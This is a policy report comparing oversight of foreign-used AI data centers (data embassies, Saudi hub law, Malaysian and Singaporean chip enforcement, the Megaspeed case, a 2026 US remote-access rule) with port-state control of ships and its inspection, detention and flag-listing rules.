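The nearest thing to a flag on a data center is what lawyers call a data embassy, an arrangement under which another country's law applies inside the facility. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the first one to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg. Estonia keeps copies of important government records in a data center in Luxembourg so that the state can keep functioning if an attack disables its systems at home. Luxembourg agreed to treat the premises as inviolable, much like an embassy, so its officials normally need Estonia's consent to enter.

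This arrangement raises few supervision problems because the only tenant is a friendly government that stores its own records. Saudi Arabia has proposed extending the idea to commercial customers. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which defines a hub as a data center or a physically separate part of one. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) and DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) describe three kinds of hub.

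| Hub | Who runs it | Who uses it | Whose law applies | Treaty between the two states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, the "guest country" | That government only | The guest country's | Yes |
| Extended | An authorised operator | The operator or its subscribers | The guest country's, for the operator's services | Yes |
| Virtual | A Saudi-based provider | The provider's customers | For customers' content, that of an approved foreign state where the customer has its domicile or is incorporated | Not necessarily |

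In the first two kinds of hub, the treaty would settle which government could give which orders. The virtual hub works differently. Suppose the South Korean developer from the earlier example rented computing from a Saudi provider, and Saudi Arabia had approved South Korea for this purpose. The provider would have to comply with Korean law on the developer's content, so a Korean order to hand over files would presumably bind it. But if the provider refused, only Saudi officials could enter its premises by force.

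A Saudi hub would let foreign tenants operate under their own country's law, unlike an open registry, which places foreign shipowners under the law of the registry state. This could strengthen supervision, because a treaty for a private or extended hub could grant the permission that the *Lotus* rule requires, for example by allowing the home state's inspectors to visit. But a treaty could also keep Saudi officials out without requiring anyone else to inspect, and then neither government might know what the computers were doing.

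The virtual hub also has a loophole familiar from shipping. The applicable law can depend on where the customer is incorporated, so a company could set up a subsidiary in whichever approved state had the most convenient law. If Saudi Arabia approved Singapore, a customer like Spring (SG), the ByteDance subsidiary at Glomfjord, could come under Singapore's law instead of China's.

Saudi Arabia has not enacted the draft, according to *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide by the law firm CMS. The guide also notes that, despite its name, the draft contains no framework for regulating AI. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* reports that the draft left the Council of Ministers to choose the regulator later.

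### Malaysia's permit for chips that leave

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit for all exports, transhipment and transit of high-performance US AI chips, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). The trade ministry, MITI, issued the directive under the Strategic Trade Act's catch-all clause, which covers goods that are not on the country's control list. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* links the directive to growing concern that traders were using Malaysia to get around US export controls. The directive (MITI, 2025) also covers computers that contain the chips and warns that a false declaration may lead to enforcement under the Act.

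It is less clear how much an exporter must disclose unprompted. Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*, a Malaysian law firm's summary, describes a duty to give at least 30 days' notice if the exporter knows or believes that the chips may be put to a restricted use. An exporter might therefore give no notice and claim to have suspected nothing, and officials would have to prove what the exporter knew.

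On either reading, the directive covers chips that leave Malaysia, so a company that keeps its servers in Johor and rents them to a foreign developer does not need the permit. Malaysia's customs officers could record every server that crosses the border without learning anything about the tenants.

Teoh reports that Nvidia requires its cloud partners to supply some know-your-customer information and to limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. Nvidia thus asks questions about tenants that Malaysia does not, somewhat as classification societies inspect ships for flag states. But Nvidia answers to its shareholders and the US government, and has no duty to share its findings with Malaysia.

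### Singapore and the Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how much a host state can do with ordinary criminal law. Its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, imports its own servers and AI chips and installs them in rented data centers, according to *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026). The business therefore falls under at least two host states, none of which sees all of it.

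The US Commerce Department has been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed broke export controls. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. The main allegation is that the company diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. This is distinct from renting Chinese customers chips that stay in Malaysia, which the controls did not prohibit.

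Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired a US law firm to count its chips and verify its compliance. A full count could be important evidence, because chips still in their racks cannot have gone to China, but it would not identify who had used them.

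No government has publicly established that a diversion took place. On 23 November 2026 the United States moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, which makes it very difficult for them to buy US technology. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but no actual case of it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), a blog post that quotes the rule.

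*Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) gives the fullest account of what a host state did. In February 2025 the police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, for possible false declarations about server purchases. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. Investigators wanted to know whether someone had then sent them to another country, contrary to the companies' declarations.

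To find out, the police needed records from the countries where the servers came from and where they went. The ministry said the American server maker Supermicro had cooperated only to a limited extent, and the police say they received little help with the company from the US authorities despite asking several times. In February 2026 the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave Huang a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information and barred Huang from returning to Singapore. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

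The two governments also investigated Megaspeed separately for some time. The US investigation began in 2024, and Singapore's had been running for four months when Singapore learned of the US interest on 24 June 2025, the day American officials carried out an inspection with the company's consent. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that same month, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). The US government listed the company about 17 months later.

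Singapore has shown that it will prosecute, charging four people and four companies between February 2025 and July 2026. The offences include fraud over server purchases and carry up to 20 years in prison. But these cases depend on someone having lied in Singapore. A company that told the truth about renting its chips to a foreign military contractor, for example, would not have committed that kind of fraud.

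Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has said that Singapore does not enforce US export controls but does not want companies to use the country to evade them. Wong Pei Ting (2026) reports in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* that the two governments are working on a mechanism that would let the United States do its own enforcement. Depending on its terms, the mechanism could give US officials Singapore's consent, which they otherwise lack. Stan (2026) reports in *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* that Singapore is also asking Washington how the November chip rule will work.

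Malaysia moved more slowly. On 10 November its trade minister said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence and no foreign government had made a formal request. Three days later the ministry said that it had never cleared Speedmatrix or Megaspeed and was checking with customs whether their chips had left the country, as AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports. Officials had visited data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but only as part of routine monitoring. By 19 November a deputy minister had promised a wider review of chip shipments, according to Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026). Malaysia had the authority to look earlier, but it had been waiting for other governments to bring it evidence about machines in its own territory.

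### AI laws with few binding duties

A host might also learn about its tenants through general AI law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) collects the rules of 19 countries and the European Union on general-purpose AI (models that can perform many different tasks). It covers Singapore and the UAE but not Malaysia, Saudi Arabia or Norway. Five researchers read the original legal texts and recorded each provision on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, or reporting serious incidents.

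Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of these subjects, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. The rest were in guidance, strategies and similar documents. No jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to have their models evaluated. Many governments had set up bodies to study AI models, but almost none of these bodies had the power to act on what they found.

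The study excludes defense and national security measures, so it may understate what governments can do with export controls. It examines rules about AI models, and a country could adopt all of them without learning who rents the chips in its data centers. Still, the results suggest that most hosts have no AI regulator that could order an operator to remove a dangerous tenant.

A developer gains little from moving its computing to a flag-of-convenience state when there are hardly any AI rules to escape. The EU does have binding rules, but a developer that sells in Europe cannot avoid them by training in Malaysia. The clearest case of companies using foreign data centers to avoid a law is Chinese developers getting around US chip controls. Nussbaum may still prove right, especially about smaller models that need few chips, if more countries adopt strict AI laws.

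The Human Progress essay's case for competition is stronger for permits and power connections, where a faster government can gain investment without harming anyone else. When governments compete over supervision, people in other countries may bear the harm. DeSombre found that open shipping registries improved after ports, unions and other outsiders penalised their ships, so shipping is not an example of competition working well on its own.

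### How much bargaining power hosts have

Malaysia's recent experience suggests that a host relying on US chips is vulnerable. In mid-November 2026, while the industry was still waiting for the new US controls it expected, anonymous bankers gave Teoh a rough estimate that half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stalled. They explained that a data center has nothing to sell without chips. YTL's power company, which owns its data center business, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, within a week as investors wondered how much it depended on Megaspeed.

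This kind of pressure affects the host's economy and, through it, the government. It is a very imprecise penalty for poor supervision, because it also hurts operators that know all their customers. Malaysia would have a better reason to supervise if the US government said what supervision would be enough to restore access.

Chinese chips could only partly replace US chips in Malaysia. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to run AI servers with chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but the ministry withdrew the remarks the next day. BIS had warned earlier that month that using Huawei's most advanced AI chips could violate US export rules. Demand is also a problem, because Chinese tenants come to Malaysia for US chips and can use Chinese ones at home. Huawei chips could serve Malaysia's own companies, but those companies would not easily replace its foreign customers.

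The UAE has more to offer because it has large investment funds and can connect data centers to power quickly. It has negotiated its access directly. Under the May 2025 arrangement, American companies would operate data centers in the UAE, and the UAE would align its national security rules more closely with those of the United States, including protections against chip diversion. The UAE would also pay for data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, a Saudi company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

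These deals come closer to holding a host accountable than anything in Malaysia, because a government that breaks its promises risks losing future chips. But they are also easier to breach without penalty, since the United States wants Gulf investment and markets for its companies and may hesitate to punish a failure. Its main concern is keeping chips and models away from China, so the deals may not cover other harms by tenants, such as a US developer misusing a model in Abu Dhabi.

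The UAE's position also depends on peace. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank it first among their ten countries when they leave out the war with Iran. The UAE drops to sixth, with returns 7.8% below those in the United States, if they assume that a long war delays construction by a year and raises insurance and building costs.

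## Port-state control: how ports inspect and detain foreign ships

A ship on the high seas is subject mainly to the law of its flag state, but it has to enter a port to load or unload. Ports lie in a state's internal waters, where the state has the same sovereignty as on land. It can therefore set conditions for entry, send officials aboard and stop a ship from leaving. The International Court of Justice confirmed in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that a coastal state may regulate access to its ports because it is sovereign there. Port-state control is the routine use of this power to check that foreign ships meet international rules.

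Under Article 219 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a state that finds that a ship in its port violates international seaworthiness standards and thereby threatens the marine environment must, as far as practicable, keep it from sailing. Article 218 gives port states the unusual power to investigate and prosecute an illegal discharge that a ship made on the high seas, even if the pollution never came near them. Port states have rarely used this power, and nearly all inspections deal with the ship's condition at the time of inspection.

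The main treaties on ship safety (SOLAS) and pollution (MARPOL) require their parties to give ships of non-parties "no more favourable treatment". A port in a state that has joined therefore applies the treaty's standards to every ship that enters, whatever its flag state has signed. This prevents a flag state from sparing its shipowners the cost of a treaty by staying out of it. A version of the European inspection agreement published on the Latvian legal portal Likumi.lv extends the principle to ships too small for the treaties to cover.

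Directive (EU) 2024/3099, which amends Directive 2009/16/EC, requires inspectors to examine a ship more closely from the start if its flag state has not joined one of the listed treaties (European Parliament and Council, 2024). The exceptions are three treaties on liability for oil spills and wrecks, for which a certificate from a state that has joined can be enough. Registering a ship in a state that has stayed out of a treaty therefore gives the owner no advantage in EU ports and usually brings a longer inspection.

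### The Amoco Cadiz and the Paris Memorandum

European maritime authorities first agreed to coordinate inspections in The Hague in 1978. According to IAPH's *Paris Memorandum of Understanding*, that agreement dealt mainly with living and working conditions on board. That March, just before the agreement took effect, the supertanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of crude oil. The ship belonged to an American oil company and flew the Liberian flag, so France had no part in supervising it. After a public outcry, governments negotiated a broader agreement that also covered safety and pollution.

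Fourteen countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, or Paris MoU, in January 1982, and it took effect that July. It now has 27 active members, covering Canada and most of coastal Europe. Russia has been suspended since 2022. Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* explains that authorities join voluntarily, but must first ratify the relevant conventions and have enough trained inspectors.

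The memorandum is an agreement between maritime authorities, not a treaty, but it has the force of law for EU members because the EU has written its procedures into directives, as the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/1146* (2025) sets out. Britain, now outside the EU, applies the scheme through its own regulations, which the government notice *MSN 1832 (M) Amendment 2* (2025) summarises.

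### How a port selects a ship

Inspectors cannot board every ship, so they calculate a risk profile for each one. Under the directive, which member states must apply from 6 July 2027, a ship gets points for features that make problems more likely.

| Feature of the ship | Points |
|---|---|
| Passenger ship, bulk carrier, or oil, gas or chemical tanker | 1 |
| More than 12 years old | 1 |
| Flag with a poor detention record | 2 |
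| Classification society with a poor record | 1 |
| Managing company with a poor record | 2 |
| More than six deficiencies in one inspection in the past 36 months | 1 |
| Two or more detentions in the past 36 months | 1 |
| More than two environmental deficiencies in one inspection in the past 36 months | 1 |

Five points make a ship high risk. A low-risk ship must meet a separate list of conditions, including no detentions in the past 36 months and a flag, classification society and company with good records. All other ships are standard risk. The present system is much the same. In a May press release, the Paris MoU (2026) describes the most notable changes as the environmental score and new ways of grading flags and classification societies.

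Suppose the Greek-owned bulk carrier from the registration example arrives in Rotterdam at 13 years old, still under the Liberian flag. It gets two points for its type and age and none for its flag. If its management company has a poor record across its fleet, the total rises to four. A single inspection in the past three years that found eight deficiencies would then make it high risk. The company counts for as much as the flag in this scoring, so a manager with a bad record does not escape attention by registering its ships in a respectable country.

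How often inspectors board a ship depends on its risk profile. They may inspect a high-risk ship five months after its last inspection in the region, and must do so after six. For a standard-risk ship the figures are 10 and 12 months, and for a low-risk ship 24 and 36. A clean record can therefore spare an owner several inspections and the time they take.

Some events trigger an inspection regardless of the schedule, such as a collision on the way into port or a warning from another member state. Inspectors may also board after a complaint from a crew member or a report from a harbour pilot. Pilots must report anything they see in their normal work that might endanger safety, which gives the authorities a source of information independent of the shipowner.

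The rules still allow gaps in coverage. Each country has an annual share of the region's inspections. It may miss up to 10% of the compulsory ones, or up to 40% if more ships are due for inspection in its ports than its share covers.

### What happens on board

The inspector first checks the ship's papers. The directive lists more than twenty certificates and documents, covering everything from tonnage to sewage equipment to the officers' qualifications. The inspector also walks through the engine room and the crew's quarters to judge the ship's general condition. If everything looks right, an ordinary inspection can end there.

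An inspection goes further if the inspector finds "clear grounds". IMO's *Port State Control* defines these as reasons to believe that the ship or its equipment does not substantially match its certificates, or that the crew do not know essential procedures. An inspector in Rotterdam might find a fire door that no longer closes, although the ship has a valid safety certificate. That could justify testing the fire pumps or asking the crew to hold a fire drill.

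Inspectors check certificates first because the flag state and its classification society have already surveyed the ship, and the port mainly checks their work. An inspector could not repeat a full survey in a few hours on board. High-risk ships receive an expanded inspection, as do tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships more than 12 years old, such as the Greek carrier. The expanded inspection covers a fixed list of risk areas whether or not the inspector has found clear grounds. The directive calls for at least two inspectors where possible.

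A ship can have valid documents and still be badly run. In late 2025, Paris MoU inspectors ran a three-month campaign on the equipment that treats ballast water, the water a ship carries for stability. Most ships had the right documents, but inspectors often found systems that did not work properly or crews that did not know how to use them. The IMO revised its advice to inspectors around the same time. The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *IMO Procedures for Port State Control 2025* (2026) warns shipowners that the new version leaves much less tolerance for "paper compliance".

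According to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), members carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and found at least one deficiency in 60% of them. They recorded 51,797 deficiencies, or about three per inspection. Fire safety accounted for 17%, the largest share. Most deficiencies do not stop a ship from sailing, and the inspector sets a deadline for the crew or owner to fix them.

### Detention and refusal of access

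An inspector who finds a serious danger to the ship, its crew or the environment can detain the ship until the danger is removed. Paris MoU members did this 688 times in 2025, in 4.18% of inspections. The owner may appeal, but the ship stays in port in the meantime. International rules require inspectors to avoid undue delay, and under SOLAS an owner can claim compensation for an unjustified detention.

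If the port has no suitable repair yard, the authorities can let the ship sail to one elsewhere, under conditions set out in the Paris MoU's *Refusal of Access (Banning) Procedure and Notification Checklist* (2020). A ship that never arrives at the yard, or that leaves port without permission, loses access to every port in the region for at least a year.

Under the amended directive, EU ports must also refuse entry to a ship after its third detention in 24 months, or in 36 months if its flag has a poor record. The first ban lasts at least three months, the second at least 12 and the third at least 24. To return after a third ban, the ship needs a well-performing flag, a recognised classification society and a company with a good record. If it does not meet these conditions after 24 months, the ban becomes permanent.

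Members issued 19 bans in 2025, up from 15 in 2024 and 11 in 2023. Of these 45 bans, 33 were for repeated detentions, 11 for missing a visit to a repair yard, and one for leaving port while under detention. Bans are rare compared with the roughly 2,000 detentions over the same three years, but the prospect of a ban may explain some of the repairs.

Detention costs a shipowner money within hours, because an idle ship earns nothing while its wages, loan payments and port fees continue. A flag state can take years to act, which is longer than customers will wait for their cargo. The flag state pays no fine, and detention affects it only through the pressure from shipowners that DeSombre described.

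### Why ports inspect together

A strict port can lose business to a lax one. If Rotterdam detained substandard ships and nearby Antwerp did not, their owners would send them to Antwerp, and the cargo would reach the same customers by road. Each port would then have a reason to inspect a little less than its neighbour. The preamble to the *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (Centre for International Law, 2019) refers to the need to avoid distorting competition between ports.

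Members use the same standards, divide up the inspections and share the results. The European Maritime Safety Agency in Lisbon runs a database, THETIS, that holds every ship's inspection history. EU ports must report each arrival and departure to it within three hours, and inspectors enter their findings as soon as their inspection report is complete. An officer in Antwerp can see what a colleague found in Rotterdam last week, and a ban in either port applies in both.

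Sharing also benefits well-kept ships. Maritime Cyprus' *IMO* (2026) notes that coordination saves a ship from repeated inspections as it moves along a coast, so the owners of these ships have some reason to support the system. Much of the data is public on the websites of the Paris MoU and Equasis, so a cargo owner, insurer or bank can look up a ship before using, insuring or financing it.

Eight other regional groups follow a similar model, and the United States Coast Guard runs its own programme. Coordination is much weaker between regions than within them. A ship that Europe has banned can still trade where the ban does not apply. In July 2025, according to PortNews, an IMO sub-committee supported a global database for exchanging inspection results in real time but still had to work out the costs.

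### Sorting flags by their detentions

Each year the Paris MoU sorts flags into a white, a grey and a black list. It counts inspections and detentions over three years and includes every flag with at least 30 inspections. The method allows for chance because a simple detention rate would be unfair to small fleets, where one or two unlucky detentions can raise the rate sharply.

With N inspections, the limits between the lists are

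Np ± (0.5 + 1.645√(Np(1 − p)))

where p is 0.07, the detention rate that the Paris MoU has chosen as its yardstick. Np is the number of detentions one would expect at that rate. The square root is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far chance alone moves a result from what one expects. Multiplying it by 1.645 means that a flag whose true rate is exactly 7% has only about a 5% chance of landing on the black list by bad luck. The 0.5 corrects for the fact that detentions come in whole numbers.

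For a flag with 200 inspections, the expected number of detentions at a 7% rate is 14. The standard deviation is √(14 × 0.93), or about 3.61, and 1.645 times that is 5.94. Adding 0.5 gives a margin of 6.44 on either side of 14, so the limits are 20.44 and 7.56. A flag with 21 or more detentions goes on the black list, one with 8 to 20 on the grey list, and one with 7 or fewer on the white list.

From July 2026, 40 flags are on the white list, 19 on the grey list and 10 on the black list. A few of these flags show how much the number of inspections matters.

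| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Sierra Leone | 172 | 10 | 5.8% | Grey |
| Tunisia | 31 | 5 | 16.1% | Grey |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

Panama and Sierra Leone have almost the same detention rate, but only Panama is on the white list. Its thousands of inspections leave little doubt that its true rate is below 7%, while Sierra Leone's 172 are too few to be sure. Tunisia has a rate of 16% but avoids the black list because it also has too few inspections to be sure of its true rate. Under the formula, a flag needs at least 50 inspections to reach the white list, even if it has no detentions. The Paris MoU nevertheless lists Poland and Canada as white, with no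 detentions in 43 and 35 inspections respectively.

The fixed yardstick is higher than the actual detention rate of about 4%, so a flag can do worse than average and still make the white list, as Panama does.

### What changes in July 2027

The 2024 directive has not yet changed the formula or the names of the lists. It entered into force in January 2025, but member states have until 6 July 2027 to apply it (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/3099*, 2024). The current lists remain valid until that date, according to the Paris MoU's *White, Grey and Black List*.

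After that, the lists will be called high, medium and low performance. Paris MoU members agreed in principle on these names and a new method in 2019. The European Commission expects to adopt the details for flags in 2027, replacing its *Commission Regulation (EU) No 801/2010* (2010), the legal basis for the present formula.

The Paris MoU has published its new method for grading classification societies, which it describes as consistent with the one for flags. The Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation* explains that a society will rank high if its detention rate is below the overall average, and low if its rate is at least twice the average. Special criteria will prevent a single detention from giving a society with few inspections a low ranking.

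If flags follow the same rule, the open registries of Liberia, at 4.4%, and Panama, at 5.9%, would fall from the top list to the middle one, because the average rate for 2023 to 2025 was about 4.0%. Their ships, which account for nearly a quarter of all inspections in the region, could then no longer qualify as low risk. Many would face an inspection at least every 12 months instead of every 36. The Marshall Islands, at 3.2%, would stay on the top list.

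A yardstick based on the average also moves with it. If every flag improved at the same pace, about as many would remain below average as before. That keeps pressure on registries, but a flag could lose its place without its ships getting any worse. The Tokyo MoU, a group that covers much of Asia and the Pacific, already uses the names high, medium and low in its *Flag performance list 2025*, though its published limits still match the old formula with the 7% yardstick.

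### Whether inspections make ships safer

A list of detentions doesn't show whether stopping those ships did any good. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) estimated that the number of deficiencies reported at a ship's next inspection fell by 63%. The estimate came from about 4,000 inspections by the Swedish Maritime Administration between 1996 and 2001, using a statistical model that allowed for differences such as a ship's age, type and flag.

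This large drop fits the simple explanation that owners repair what inspectors tell them to. But some of it may have happened anyway, because a ship that is at its worst at one inspection will tend to look better at the next, even if the owner has done nothing special. The comparison also includes only ships that were inspected again, so it would miss any bad ship that its owner scrapped or moved to other waters. Fewer deficiencies are also only an indirect sign of safety, since an owner could fix every item on the inspector's list and still train the crew badly.

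Accidents are a better measure of safety, but they are rare, so researchers need data on many ships. *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections* (Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij, 2011) uses data on more than half a million ship arrivals from 2002 to 2007, including port-state inspections in the United States and Australia and three industry-run inspection schemes. It estimates how much an inspection reduced a ship's chance of total loss and converts that reduction into a monetary value.

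A port-state inspection saved between about $70,000 and $190,000 on average. Cutting the probability of a $50 million loss by 0.2 percentage points, for example, would save an average of $100,000. The median saving was much lower, between about $20,000 and $45,000, because most ships were unlikely to sink with or without an inspection. Older and larger ships accounted for more of the benefit, which supports using risk profiles to choose which ships to inspect. Even the median saving is probably well above the cost of sending an inspector or two aboard for a few hours.

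Industry inspections had even higher estimated benefits, especially for tankers. Oil companies often inspect a tanker before they hire it, and can turn it down. Customers may therefore be as useful as officials in raising standards, at least where they'd share the blame for an accident.

Neither study was an experiment. Inspectors choose ships that look dangerous, so a simple comparison would show more accidents among inspected ships and make inspections seem harmful. Researchers can adjust for a ship's age, type and flag, but not for unrecorded signs of danger, such as rust that an officer noticed from the quay. This would tend to make inspections look less useful than they are. Other unrecorded differences could make inspections look more useful than they are, for example if careful owners sent their ships more often to ports with frequent inspections. Together, the studies make it likely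 that inspections help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Inspectors differ, and some ships stay away

The inspector also affects the result. *Port State Control inspections in the European Union* (Graziano, Cariou and colleagues, 2018) examined about 32,000 inspections from 2014 and 2015. After allowing for ship characteristics, it still found differences between member states in the number of deficiencies and the likelihood of detention, even though these countries had worked under the same directive for several years and trained their inspectors together. The size of the inspection team and the inspectors' professional backgrounds helped to explain the differences.

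Cariou, Mejia and Wolff studied more than 26,000 inspections around the Indian Ocean in an earlier paper, *Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections* (2009). They attributed over 40% of the explained variation in detentions to the ship's age, 31% to its classification society and about 17% to where it was inspected. Some of the effect of place may come from differences between the ships that visit each port.

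Detention rates also differ between regions. Sierra Leone's ships had a detention rate of 5.8% in the Paris MoU region and 13.6% in the Tokyo MoU region, where the flag is on the low-performance list. In the Black Sea region, inspectors detained 6.78% of ships in 2025, the highest rate since 2007, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. The Black Sea may receive worse ships or have stricter inspectors, and the detention rate alone is not enough to tell which. DNV's *IMO III 12* reports that the IMO was still working in 2026 to make inspections more consistent.

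Changes in detention rates over time also need careful interpretation. The Paris MoU's rate rose from 2.99% in 2019 to 4.18% in 2025. The organisation treats this as a possible sign of falling standards, but it found no particular kind of deficiency that explained the rise. A rate can also rise because inspectors get better at choosing which ships to inspect. When a flag has a low grade, its ships get more thorough inspections, which will probably find more faults.

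Ships that never enter a port do not appear in these statistics. The Paris MoU warned in 2026 that some ships pass through its members' waters while avoiding their ports, as tankers in the shadow fleet often do. In 2025 its members made only two inspections of Gabon-flagged ships and eight of Gambia-flagged ships. Neither flag has enough inspections to appear on the white, grey or black list, so checking only for black-listed flags would miss two of the registries that have caused most concern.

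Even when a ship calls at a port, forged papers can mislead an inspector. The Paris MoU is preparing guidance for cases where inspectors suspect a fraudulent registration or certificate.

### Refusing port to illegal fishing

Fishing boats that break the rules far out at sea are hard to catch in the act, but they must eventually land their fish. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's Port State Measures Agreement uses their need for a port to target illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing, which includes fishing without a licence and hiding a catch from the authorities. Governments adopted the agreement in 2009, and it took effect in 2016. It has around 80 parties, counting the European Union as one.

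Before arriving, a foreign vessel must request permission to enter and give the port its identity, its licences and details of the fish on board. If the port state has sufficient proof of illegal fishing, it must refuse entry. Being on a regional fisheries organisation's list of illegal vessels can count as that proof. The state may instead let the vessel in for inspection, provided it then takes action at least as effective as refusing entry. There is an exception for vessels in distress.

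Once a vessel is in port, officials must deny it the use of the port if it lacks a valid licence, or if clear evidence shows that it caught its fish in breach of a coastal state's rules. It then cannot land or transfer its catch, take on fuel or supplies, or go into dry dock, unless the crew's safety or health requires it. Fish spoils and fuel runs out, so a refusal can cost the owner the proceeds of a whole voyage.

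The port can also ask the flag state to confirm that the catch complied with the rules of the relevant regional fisheries organisation. If the flag state does not reply within a reasonable time, the port must deny the vessel its services, whereas under ordinary port-state control an inspector has to find something wrong with a ship before detaining it. This rule makes a registry that cannot or will not answer questions about its vessels a poor choice for anyone who wants to sell fish.

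The rule transfers fairly well to computing. A chip supplier could ask a host state to confirm who uses a data center, and stop deliveries if the state did not answer. The host would then have a reason to find out before being asked.

The fishing agreement depends on enough ports taking part and having officials who can check the claims. A vessel can go to a port in a country outside the agreement, or transfer its catch at sea to a carrier ship that mixes it with legal fish. A party may also exempt container ships carrying previously landed fish, unless there are clear grounds to suspect a link to illegal fishing. When such fish reaches a strict port, an inspector may have only the paperwork from an earlier port to rely on.

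## The US rule of November 2026: chip licences that depend on a data center's tenants

Port-state control works because ships have to keep returning to port. A data center stays where it is, so a foreign government that wants influence over its tenants has to control something else the site needs. That could be the chips, the cloud platform through which tenants use them, the money that pays for them, or the customers who buy what the tenants produce. Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier's permission to deliver advanced AI chips to a data center depends partly on who rents computing there.

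### What could take the place of a port

Shipowners need ports, a detention costs them money immediately, and a ship will probably return soon, giving inspectors another chance to find anything they missed. No control point in computing has all of these advantages.

| Control point | Who could use it | When it takes effect | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | The United States, through export controls | When a site buys, adds or replaces chips | Chips already delivered keep working |
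| Cloud platform | The operator's home government | At any time | The tenant can rent from an operator in another country |
| Finance | Governments of lenders and investors | Before construction and at refinancing | Rich companies and state investors need no loan |
| Access to customers | Governments of large markets | When the tenant sells its product | The tenant may sell only at home |

Cloud platforms are the closest match to ports in timing, since an operator can cut off a tenant at any moment. Richardson and colleagues traced 48% of the investment they found to US operators, so the US government could reach a large part of the market this way. But a tenant that Microsoft turned away could rent similar chips from a company in Singapore or Britain. US export law also did not clearly cover renting computing power.

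Lenders can stop a project before construction starts. A Malaysian investment banker told Teoh that "the moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you". Bankers were worried that their borrowers would lose access to chips. Their caution strengthened the threat of chip controls, but without that threat they might have paid little attention to the tenants. Lenders also may not know who the tenant is. The loan agreement for the chips at Glomfjord named Spring (SG), not its parent, ByteDance.

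Governments of large markets, such as the European Union, can put pressure on the tenant directly, wherever it trains its models. This pressure has little effect on a developer whose customers are all in its home country or one that works for its own country's military, and it has almost no effect on the host state.

Chip supply has a better combination of strengths. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that large AI developers want, and those developers cannot easily replace them. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over many chips made entirely abroad if their manufacture depended on US technology. The new rule keeps that claim worldwide for advanced computing chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

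European ports needed a joint agreement because a shipowner could avoid a strict port by using a lax one nearby. The United States can act alone as long as no other country offers comparable chips in large numbers, and it doesn't need the host country's permission. It could also use an existing licensing system, because BIS already licensed exports of these chips.

The main drawback is that a chip supplier loses most of its influence once it has delivered the chips, whereas a port can check the same ship year after year. A data center that is still growing will need more chips soon, but one that has all it needs can run for several years without another delivery. Much of the rule's complexity comes from trying to keep some control over chips after they arrive.

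### What needs a licence

In the opening summary of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to prevent foreign actors from using US-based computing power against US security and foreign policy interests. It lists better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the possible uses. The bureau presents the new control as an extension of an existing one. A company headquartered in China already needed a US licence to receive advanced chips, even at a subsidiary abroad, and now a data center also needs a licence to rent such a company a large number of those chips.

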